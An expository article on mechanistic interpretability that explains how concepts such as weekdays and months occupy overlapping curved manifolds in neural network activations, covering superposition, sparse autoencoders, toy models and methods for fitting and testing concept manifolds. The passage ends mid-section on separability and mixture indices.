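# Overlapping manifolds in neural representations: how to measure them and what they mean for interpreting features

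## What it means for concepts to overlap in a latent space

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. The list that one layer computes for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word), is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space or latent space. In large language models, d is often several thousand. Inputs with something in common tend to have activations in related parts of this space, and mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, builds on this. Someone who knows which part of the space corresponds to which concept can infer from an activation some of what the network has extracted from its input.

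Many concepts occupy curved shapes in a latent space, and these shapes overlap. "Overlap" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, and a method that measures one can be useless for measuring the other. Distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### Directions and features

In the simplest picture, each concept has a direction, given by a unit vector v. The dot product of an input's activation with v, called its projection, measures how much of the concept the input contains. For example, suppose d = 3, "written in French" has the direction (1, 0, 0), and "legal text" has the direction (0, 1, 0). A French contract might have the activation (2, 0.5, 0), whose projection onto the French direction is 2.

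*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stated this picture in general form, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature has a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that linear features represent all concepts best, from a weak version, that they do so for some concepts. The weak version has good support, since linear readouts work for many concepts and adding a single vector to an activation often changes a model's behaviour as intended. There are many counterexamples to the strong version.

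"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and committed to none. Barez and colleagues use the word for a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. Their definition is useful here because it doesn't require the structure to be a straight line.

Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 statement combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour means that features add up when they occur together and that a feature's representation scales with its intensity. Olah thought this mattered far more than one-dimensionality, and features can behave linearly without being one-dimensional.

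### Why the days of the week need a circle

Days of the week are the standard example of this failure. If they lie along a single direction, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, Sunday and Monday are as far apart as possible even though they are adjacent days. Adding days also fails, because three days after Saturday (5) is 8, which doesn't correspond to any day.

Placing the days on a circle fixes both problems. Day number α has coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), so each day is 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. Sunday and Monday are now 0.87 apart, like every other pair of neighbours, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart. Adding three days means rotating by three steps, which takes Saturday to Tuesday.

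Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in the language models GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", pairing each weekday with a duration of one to seven days. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. To test whether the models use the circle, they overwrote a model's position on it with that of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the output almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 answered only 8 prompts correctly, when random guessing would get about 7, so a model can have the circle without using it to do this task.

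Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The circle's cosine and sine are not independent one-dimensional features, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. The researchers note that real activations meet the criterion only to a degree.

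Another objection, harder to dismiss, is that there may be seven separate weekday features whose directions happen to form a ring. Olah suggested looking between the days. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous object. Engels and colleagues tried "very early" and "very late" on each day in Mistral 7B, and the points shifted towards the previous and the next day. But in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text, with every word as its own yes-or-no feature. The twelve month names still formed a circle, because the months occur together in a cyclical pattern in the text. A ring in a plot is therefore a reason to run further tests, but it doesn't by itself show that the concepts form one continuous object.

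### Intrinsic dimension, span and concept manifold

A shape's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions in its span, the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough to locate a point on it, and embedding dimension two, because its span is a plane.

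The gap between the two numbers can be much wider. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats a concept as a space of possible values (a line for time, a plane or sphere for location) and its representation as a continuous map that sends different values to different points of activation space. The image of that map is the concept manifold. For release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, the map turns a line into a curve. Modell writes the curve as

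φ(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + … + u_k f_k(z),

where z is the date, each f is some function of the date, each u is the direction that carries it, and k is the embedding dimension. In the model Llama 2-7b he examined the five leading functions for time, and 32 for places in the United States, a concept with only two coordinates.

A network that represents years along a curve bending through five dimensions can have a projection that is high for the 1970s and low for the years before and after. If the years lay on a straight line, every projection would only rise or fall with the date. Modell's five time functions roughly separate the decades after a rotation that makes them easier to read, and some of the location functions pick out single states.

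A feature's intensity can also add a dimension. When Engels and colleagues plotted the weekday points in GPT-2, the leading component tracked how strongly the feature was active and set the radius of the circle, so the whole shape was closer to a cone, which has two intrinsic coordinates and spans three dimensions.

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat and smooth at close range. Activations are a finite set of points, and no one has shown that they lie on such a space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede in a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In practice, they use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure near which activations appear to lie, and they treat the strict definition as a working assumption.

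### Two situations that "overlap" confuses

In an image classifier that sorts photographs of single animals into cats and dogs, each photograph's activation belongs to exactly one class. As pose, lighting and breed vary, the activations for each class form a cloud of points. Overlap here is a relation between these two sets of points. If the clouds intersect, some activations could have come from either class, and no boundary of any shape can fully separate the classes. The clouds may also be disjoint but impossible to separate with a flat boundary, for instance when one class forms a ring of radius 1 and the other a ring of radius 3 around the same centre.

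When a language model reads "on a Monday in January", the weekday and month concepts are both active, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two classes the activation belongs to. The activation plausibly contains a contribution from each concept, and overlap here is between the spans of these contributions. If the weekday plane and the month plane share a dimension, measuring the weekday contribution also picks up part of the month contribution.

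The two kinds of overlap don't always occur together. The concentric rings lie in one plane, so their spans coincide, but they have no point in common, and a circular boundary at radius 2 separates them perfectly. A researcher who compared only the spans would report total overlap. By contrast, two circles in different planes can cross at a point while their spans share only a line. From here on, "intersection" refers to common points and "shared dimensions" to common directions in the spans.

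### Activations as sums of points

Bhalla and colleagues put the situation with several active concepts into a formula that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ f_i(m_i), summed over the concepts i in S.

Here x is the activation, S is the set of concepts active on this input, m_i is a point on the manifold of concept i (such as a particular day or month), and f_i places that point in the activation space. S is small compared with the network's total number of concepts. Modell's version adds a term for everything in the input that the chosen concepts leave out, which is useful because nobody has a full list of concepts.

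The linear representation hypothesis is a special case in which every manifold is a ray, the set of non-negative multiples of one direction v_i. A point on a ray is fixed by its strength a_i, so f_i(m_i) = a_i v_i and the formula becomes x = Σ a_i v_i, the sum from Elhage and colleagues.

Suppose d = 3 and two concepts, weekday and month, each lie on a circle of radius 1. The weekday circle is in the plane of the first two axes, with Monday at (1, 0, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78, 0). The month circle is in the plane of the last two, with January at (0, 1, 0), April at (0, 0, 1) and July at (0, −1, 0). The planes share the second axis. Adding Monday and April gives (1, 0, 1), which projects onto the weekday plane as exactly Monday. Adding Monday and January gives (1, 1, 0), whose projection points at 45 degrees, and the nearest weekday is Tuesday, at 51.4 degrees. With July instead, the nearest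 weekday is Sunday. This error is called interference, and its size and sign depend on the other concept's position on its own manifold.

The information is still there, though. If you know both circles, a first coordinate of 1 allows only Monday, a third coordinate of 0 allows January or July, and the second coordinate then rules out July. But a linear readout can't fully recover both the day and the month. If days and months are independent and uniformly distributed, the best linear estimate of the weekday's second coordinate captures half its variance. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats this as the difference between a feature being linearly represented and being linearly accessible. Prieto and colleagues likewise call superposition linear when a linear decoder can recover the features, and non-linear when only a non-linear decoder can.

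Bhalla and colleagues present the additive mixture as a model to reason with and explicitly do not claim that real networks obey it. Modell's method also assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the input. Ordinary text will often violate this assumption. For example, a mention of Christmas makes December more likely.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

In the made-up example, two planes with a total of four dimensions had to fit into three. This is an example of superposition, which occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the concepts add up to more than d. When every concept is a ray, this reduces to the older condition from Elhage and colleagues, that there are more features than dimensions. Superposition makes some interference unavoidable, but a network can tolerate it when few concepts are active at once. Modell uses "superposition" more loosely,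 to mean the additive combination itself, even when there are enough dimensions for all the concepts.

Superposition is a claim about a whole space, whereas polysemanticity is observed in single neurons, the individual entries of the activation list. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features even though there is no superposition, and rotating the coordinates recovers each feature without interference.

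Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Nothing in the architecture singles out the coordinate axes of this stream, so we should expect its neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several concepts. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only weak evidence that two concepts share dimensions.

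### The sparse autoencoder

With many concepts in one space and no list of them, researchers need a way to find candidate features without labels. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Bhalla and colleagues, training searches for the matrices W and D that minimise, over many activations,

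‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW).

The activation x is a row vector of d numbers. The encoder W maps it to c numbers, where c is usually several times d, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which gives the code z. Each of the c rows of the dictionary D is a unit vector in activation space, and an atom is one of these vectors together with its value in z. The product zD is the sum of the active atoms' vectors, each multiplied by its value, so ‖x − zD‖² is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) measures how far the code is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of this term relative to the reconstruction error.

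The classic choice for R, as Barez and colleagues describe it, is the sum of the values in z. It replaces the number of active atoms, which is hard to train on because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Fixing the length of the atoms prevents training from reducing the sum by shrinking every value and stretching the atoms to compensate. Newer designs often just keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero.

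zD has the same form as the ray version of the additive mixture, with one direction per atom and a strength that cannot be negative. Tuesday lies at (0.62, 0.78) in the weekday plane. Two atoms along the axes can rebuild it exactly with values that sum to 1.40, and one atom pointing at Tuesday can do so with a value of 1. The penalty is lower for the dedicated atom, and the same holds for every other day that lies off the axes. An SAE may therefore return either a circle or a handful of weekday detectors that look unrelated, and which one it returns affects what we can conclude from a single atom.

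These definitions determine the order of work. An investigator who understands why concepts share dimensions in a network knows how much overlap to expect. The investigator can then fit one concept's manifold, test that it is real, and measure the dimensions it shares with other concepts or, where each activation has a single class, how separable the classes are. It is safe to interpret the atoms of an SAE and regroup those that belong to one manifold only after these steps. The investigator can then divide the credit for an output among overlapping features, and test that attribution with steering and patching, which change activations to see how the model's behavior changes.

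## Why networks let concepts share dimensions

Some overlap is unavoidable if a layer stores enough concepts. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and every concept has a three-dimensional span, like the cone that the weekdays form in GPT-2. At most 1,365 such spans (4,096 / 3, rounded down) can lie at right angles to one another. If the layer stores more concepts than that, projecting onto some spans must pick up part of others. A curve that ripples through more dimensions keeps its neighbouring values further apart, but its larger span lowers the limit. With 32-dimensional spans, like the one Modell examined for places in the United States, the limit is 128.

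An activation can be unambiguous even in a layer that stores a hundred thousand concepts, provided few of them are active at once. If 64 concepts are active on one token and each spans three dimensions, together they need only 192 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. Someone who knows which 64 are active has 4,096 equations for 192 unknowns, and there is exactly one solution as long as the 64 spans are linearly independent. If the active concepts are unknown, two different sets of 64 could produce the same activation only if some set of 128 spans were linearly dependent. Those spans need only 384 dimensions, so they will be independent unless they are specially arranged.

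Even an unambiguous representation can be hard to read, because an investigator has to work out which concepts are active and which subspaces they occupy. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes both as non-convex problems, in which a search can get stuck on a wrong answer.

### Small overlaps add up

For one-dimensional features, the Welch–Rankin bound gives the size of the unavoidable overlap. If n unit vectors lie in d dimensions and n > d, at least one pair has a dot product of magnitude √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))) or more. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0148, which seems small enough to be harmless.

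But suppose that every pair overlaps by exactly this much and that 64 features are active, each with strength 1. A readout along one active feature gives 1 plus interference from the other 63. If the 63 contributions have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.12, and a threshold at 0.5 easily separates active features from inactive ones. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 0.93 and the threshold fails.

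Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved the same contrast for features that are either on or off in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. When the active features are random, a linear readout followed by a bias and a ReLU can identify on the order of d/log n of them at once. If the readout has to work for every possible combination, the number falls to order √d. With the figures above, and ignoring constants, these limits are several hundred and 64.

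The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are decoded. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width nearly quadratic in k. For k = 64, that is roughly the whole layer. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the combination with the fewest active features, can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. A network's next layer cannot run such a search, so the network may be able to use much less than an investigator can decode.

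### The 2022 toy model

These results show that good arrangements exist. To see whether training finds them, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Each input x is a list of n artificial features. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It also has an importance, which weights its error in the training loss. The network compresses x to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

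h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i. Before the ReLU, the reading of that feature is

‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i, summed over the other features j,

and the sum is the interference.

Without the ReLU, the network kept the m most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were usually active. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the network began to store more than m of them. The less important features shared dimensions first, followed by the more important ones as sparsity increased further.

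Two features in one dimension show why sparsity matters. Let w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, so that h = x_1 − x_2. If x_1 is 0.8 and x_2 is 0, the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, the ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are 0.8, h is 0 and neither feature can be recovered. When each feature is independently active half the time, the two collide in a third of the inputs that contain either one. When each is active 5% of the time, they collide in about 2.6% of those inputs. Shi and colleagues note that a linear decoder, by contrast, explains at most half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

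Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of two such features. They found that the best solution switched abruptly between leaving out the second feature, giving it the dimension to itself, and having it share the dimension with the first.

Positive interference is harder to remove. In two dimensions, five equally important features that are each active 5% of the time form a regular pentagon. If their directions have length 1, activating one feature at strength 1 gives readings of 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the 0.31s. Adding a bias of −0.45 and lengthening the directions to 1.20 brings the neighbours to 0 and restores the active feature to 1. But a feature with a true strength of 0.5 now reads 0.28. The bias suppresses false positives but also weakens faint signals, and the trained networks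 learned a milder one.

To measure the share of a dimension that each feature receives, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality,

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores gathered at a few such fractions, which correspond to pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry was probably at least partly an accident of their setup, and wrote that it seemed almost "too elegant to be true".

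Their main experiments used independent features, for which interference is noise that the network has to minimise or filter out. If real networks are similar, we would expect concepts to share dimensions when they rarely occur together, and we wouldn't expect the arrangement to reveal much about their meaning.

### When interference helps

Words in real text are correlated. Elhage and colleagues tested a few correlated features and found that training placed them at right angles to each other if there were enough dimensions, close together if there weren't, and merged them if dimensions were very scarce. In 2026, Prieto and colleagues made correlation their main subject, and their results change the overlap investigators should expect.

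In the extreme case where "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appear together, a network can give both words the same direction, with length 0.71, so that their dot product is 0.5. When both are present, each word's reading is 0.5 from the word itself plus 0.5 from interference by the other, which gives the correct value of 1 without a ReLU. This arrangement also reduces the penalty that weight decay puts on large weights, because the squared lengths sum to 1 instead of the 2 that separate unit directions would give. The drawback is that when one name occurs alone, both words read 0.5.

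The general version uses principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. If m of them capture all the variation in a set of correlated features, a linear network with m dimensions can rebuild every feature perfectly, and its squared weights sum to m. Filtering with a ReLU instead requires a squared weight of about 1 for every stored feature. Tight compression and weight decay therefore both favour arrangements that follow the correlations.

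Prieto and colleagues tested this by using the 2022 network design with their word records from Wikipedia. Each record tracked 10,000 common words in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

The month circle described earlier appeared in a network with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered the months with 98% of the variance explained (R² = 0.98), even though no two month directions were at right angles. The circle depended on space being limited. As the number of dimensions grew, the months moved towards separate directions, while the rarer Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement for longer.

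A network can use both mechanisms for the same word. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing. In real passages, its R² for the word was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

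A sensible-looking plot of directions is poor evidence that each direction works as a detector. Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered sensibly. The network can place "barometric" near other weather words even if its output doesn't indicate whether that word occurred.

Prieto and colleagues reproduced the clusters and circles on a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. But they trained that transformer to list the words seen so far rather than to predict the next one. They also can't fully explain when constructive interference outweighs filtering, so the result shows that correlations can produce these shapes but leaves open whether they produce all of them.

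### Telling a correlated set of words from a coordinate

A circle can also appear because the network needs an angle for a calculation. Prieto and colleagues call a feature presence-coding if it marks whether something, such as the word "January", is present. A value-coding feature carries a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Plotting several value-coding features together gives a map or a circle even if nothing is in superposition.

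The proposed test compares the shape with the co-occurrence statistics. The month circle matches them, so correlated presence features are enough to explain it. For contrast, one network was trained to add integers modulo 113, and another to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and test data, so there were no correlations for the networks to inherit. The integers still formed circles, and linear probes (simple readouts trained on labelled examples) predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98.

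They then checked whether the networks used these coordinates. The intact networks scored 98% on the map task and 100% on addition. Keeping only the value-coding subspace lowered accuracy to 93% and 94%, while removing only that subspace lowered it to 22% and 3%.

The test is less decisive in a language model, where both explanations can be true at once. Weekdays have a cyclical pattern in text, and a model may also need to add days, so a match with co-occurrence doesn't rule out value coding. Engels and colleagues moved the model's weekday position in Mistral 7B and saw the answer change. This shows that the model uses the plane, but it doesn't rule out value coding either, because the next layers might extract either seven separate words or one angle from the plane. Prieto and colleagues leave these mixed cases to future work.

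### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish two reasons why concepts share dimensions. Interference is incidental when unrelated concepts reuse dimensions because they seldom occur together. Their example is marine biology and abstract algebra. An investigator would like to separate such concepts. Interference is structural when concepts share a subspace because they are related, as the days of the week are, and separating them discards information.

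They illustrate structural interference with two games in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in one plane:

(1/2, √3/2, 0), (1/2, −√3/2, 0) and (−1, 0, 0).

"Heads" and "tails" lie on the remaining axis, at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Features interfere with others from the same game, but not with those from the other game. A method that returns five separate directions, as an SAE might, doesn't show which of them belong to the same game.

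Ivanov and colleagues recover the grouping with the frame operator F = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed. In this example, F is a diagonal matrix with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The value 3/2 corresponds to the plane where three features share two dimensions, and 2 corresponds to the axis where two features share one. By the 2022 measure, each hand sign has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each side of the coin has 1/2, for a total of 3, so the features use the whole space. Ivanov and colleagues proved that whenever the total equals the number of dimensions, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of F, a subspace that F stretches by one factor. The total came close to that limit in 3,200 runs of the toy model, but they haven't verified this outside toy models. F also can't separate two groups with the same factor. If the second game were another coin on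 its own axis, both axes would have the value 2, and their plane would be a single eigenspace.

The example illustrates grouping well, but it doesn't establish that the grouping is structural. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, three interchangeable features with no relationship in meaning also form an equilateral triangle. Because the triangle's sides are equal, its distances don't encode that rock beats scissors. Mutual exclusivity may be enough to produce the whole arrangement, since a player shows only one hand sign and a coin lands on only one side. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports a toy model in which two groups of mutually exclusive features each occupied their own five-dimensional subspace, with superposition within the subspaces but not between them.

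Investigators can't identify the kind of interference from the geometry alone. Co-occurrence statistics help, as do interventions that test whether the network uses the arrangement. Investigators also have to measure the amount of interference in a trained model, because the dimension count gives only a minimum.

### What superposition leaves unexplained

An essay from Apollo Research, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that even a perfect list of features would leave out how their directions are arranged. Suppose an SAE reconstructs every activation exactly and each of its atoms has an accurate verbal description. Someone given only those descriptions could assign each feature a new random direction, keeping the directions nearly at right angles. The same features would be active on the same inputs, but the weekday features would no longer be in order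 around a circle. If the original order was useful to the network, the descriptions are incomplete. Adding a table of the original directions would restore the order but not explain it.

The essay's other evidence is that two-dimensional maps of SAE features show rich neighbourhoods of related meanings, whereas they would show only noise if the descriptions had captured everything.

Prieto and colleagues answer much of this. In their networks, limited space and the correlations between words were enough to produce the neighbourhoods and the circles. The theory of superposition can therefore explain these shapes using ordinary one-dimensional features, provided that it includes the statistics of the data. Apollo Research anticipated this reply and doubted that a large table of correlations counts as understanding. The doubt is reasonable, since 10,000 words have about 50 million pairwise correlations.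 However, a few principal components may summarise much of the table.

However, the data contain no correlations that would explain the circles in modular addition. Explaining them requires knowing what the network computes, which a list of features and their co-occurrences doesn't include. Ivanov and colleagues provide a way to describe such arrangements, but not to determine what the network uses them for.

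The essay described three possible outcomes: a collection of case-by-case explanations, an addition to superposition, or a new theory that replaces it. The later work best fits the second outcome, with data statistics and the demands of the task added to superposition. We do not yet know how much of the geometry in a large language model comes from each.

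## Fitting the manifold of one concept and testing that it is real

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Their recipe is a good default because it is short:

1. Choose a concept whose values you already know, along with their order.
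2. Write prompts that vary the value and little else. For weekdays, they paired seven starting days with seven durations in questions like "What day is two days after Monday?"
3. Record the activation at one layer and one token. They used layer 28 of 32 and the last token, where the model is about to answer.
4. Reduce the activations to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.
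5. Average the activations of all prompts that have the same correct answer. Each average is called a centroid.
6. Fit a cubic spline through the centroids. This is a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly and pass exactly through every centroid.

For letters and ages, a centroid's position along the spline is its place in the sequence, and the curve is open. For weekdays and months, the position is the centroid's angle in the first two principal components, and the curve is closed.

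This procedure returns a smooth curve whatever the data look like. The evidence that a manifold is real has to come from elsewhere.

### What each choice can get wrong

The prompts alone can create the shape. In the month questions, the durations run from one to seven months, so the August centroid averages questions that start in January to July, and the September centroid averages questions that start in February to August. Neighbouring answers share six of their seven starting months. Suppose a network can't add, and its last activation contains only one random vector for the starting month and another for the duration. Every answer has each duration once, so the durations contribute equally to every centroid, and PCA removes that contribution when it subtracts the mean. The overlap in starting months remains, and PCA of the twelve centroids gives a ring in calendar order that holds about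 80% of their variance.

The weekday questions avoid this problem because each starting day occurs once for every answer. Using all twelve durations, as Engels and colleagues did in their 144 questions, would fix the month questions too. A ring fitted to the unbalanced questions is weak evidence that the ring in Llama 3.1 8B is genuine, though it may well be, since the closely related Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 questions right.

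Grouping prompts by the correct answer assumes that the model answers correctly. Llama 3 8B gets two in five weekday prompts wrong, so this grouping puts their activations into the average for a day the model didn't give. Grouping by the model's answer instead is an easy check.

The layer and token determine which version of the concept the curve describes. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the seven weekday names get 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position of such questions, but 2% at the end of ordinary sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." A fit at the answer position therefore describes a day the model is about to output, which needn't have the same geometry as a day it has just read.

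Keeping 64 components discards nothing from the weekday fit, because 49 activations span at most 48 dimensions after PCA subtracts the mean. Relying on only the first two components is riskier. In prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", Gupta and colleagues found clock time on the first component and the weekdays on the second and third. An angle computed from the first two would have mixed clock time with weekday.

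Later components can matter as well. Olah warned in a 2024 note for Anthropic that the components left out of a clean two-dimensional plot may look like noise but be essential to the distances between points. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the day and month circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, and the circles that had looked flat rose and fell along the third. It is safer to fit the spline in all the retained components and use flat plots only for display.

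Finally, only the centroids constrain the spline. A circle of radius 1 and the seven-sided polygon through the same seven points are never more than 0.1 apart. Individual weekday activations scatter by more than twice that, even after a correction for context described below. The named days alone don't show whether the representation is a smooth ring, a polygon, or seven points with nothing between them. Exact interpolation also copies sampling error into the curve. With seven independent prompts per day, a centroid's error is 38% (1/√7) of the scatter of a single prompt.

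### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

A spline has one intrinsic dimension because the investigator chose to fit a curve. Investigators can use the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) to check whether the activations are also one-dimensional. For each activation, TwoNN uses the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points lie at random, with roughly constant density, on a d-dimensional surface. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball whose radius is m times smaller has m^d times less volume, so μ exceeds m with probability m^(−d). It follows that log μ has a mean of 1/d, which gives the estimate

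d ≈ N / Σ log μ_i, summed over N activations.

Four activations with ratios of 1.10, 1.30, 1.70 and 3.04 have natural logarithms of 0.10, 0.26, 0.53 and 1.11. The mean is 0.5, so the estimated dimension is 2.

Four points are far too few, though. If the ratios are independent, the relative error is about 1/√N, which is 50% with four points and 3% with 1,000. The formula also overestimates the dimension by a factor of N/(N − 1) on average, so with four points the estimate is a third too high. When the true dimension is high, small samples instead bias the estimate downward, because most points lie near the edge of the sampled region and their nearest neighbours are too far away for the surface to look flat and evenly filled.

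Noise raises the dimension estimate, and more data can make this worse. For example, noise might move each point on a circle of radius 1 by about 0.05 in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 20 points, the average spacing along the circle is 0.31, so the estimate mostly reflects the curve. With 1,000 points, the spacing is 0.006, so the noise determines which points are close to each other and the estimate rises far above 1. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of different sizes can reveal this problem, because a trustworthy estimate stays roughly constant over a range of sample sizes.

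TwoNN suits concepts with many values, such as years or ages, but not weekdays. The nearest neighbours of a Monday prompt are usually other Monday prompts, so the result describes how Monday prompts differ from one another. TwoNN can also fail completely on the seven weekday centroids. If they form a regular heptagon, each centroid's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every ratio of those distances is 1 and the estimated dimension is infinite.

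A set of representations may also have no single dimension to estimate. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested this for token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows like r^d. Their null hypothesis was that the embeddings around each token have a smooth structure, defined more permissively than a manifold, and they often rejected it in several open models. A single dimension estimate for all tokens therefore has no clear meaning. Their result covers the whole vocabulary, including numerals, word fragments and punctuation, so activations for a single concept could still lie near a curve.

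### What distance along the curve means

Modell and colleagues define a distance between a concept's values, such as the number of years between two dates. As in Modell's later work on release dates, a continuous map sends different values to different activations, but here the activations are scaled to length 1. An interval of values then becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

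They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth function g of the squared distance between the values, and that it falls as the distance grows. For unit vectors, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. If two values are a small distance δ apart, their similarity is about 1 + g′(0)δ², so their vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) δ apart. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

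length of a path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the matching path between values.

Path length on the manifold is therefore proportional to the distance between values, but straight-line distance may not be. For example, suppose a loop sends each angle θ to (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2. Angles 60 degrees apart map to points with a cosine similarity of −0.25, while angles 120 degrees apart map to points with a similarity of +0.25, so the more distant angles look closer. The distances along the loop are 2.34 and 4.68, which are in the correct ratio.

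Modell and colleagues checked the order of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small without fitting a spline. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path along these links from 1900 to each other point. The rank correlation between path length and year was above 0.99. This is stronger evidence of order than a spline through labelled centroids, because the links don't depend on the year labels.

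Wurgaft and colleagues compared path lengths on their activation curves with path lengths on curves fitted to the model's output probabilities. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 when they used straight-line distances between activations instead. For letters and ages it was 0.999, but this is partly a result of how the curves are constructed. Both curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order, so both path lengths grow with the number of letters in between. A better baseline would be the correlation between two curves that pass through the letters in the same scrambled order, which would probably also be high.

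### One feature or several

A convincing curve may still be reducible, which Engels and colleagues define as splitting into two simpler parts that are independent or never occur together. They measure each possibility with an index.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a two-dimensional cloud of points, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles, sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and used the lowest mutual information as the index. A low index suggests that the cloud has independent parts.

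The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²]).

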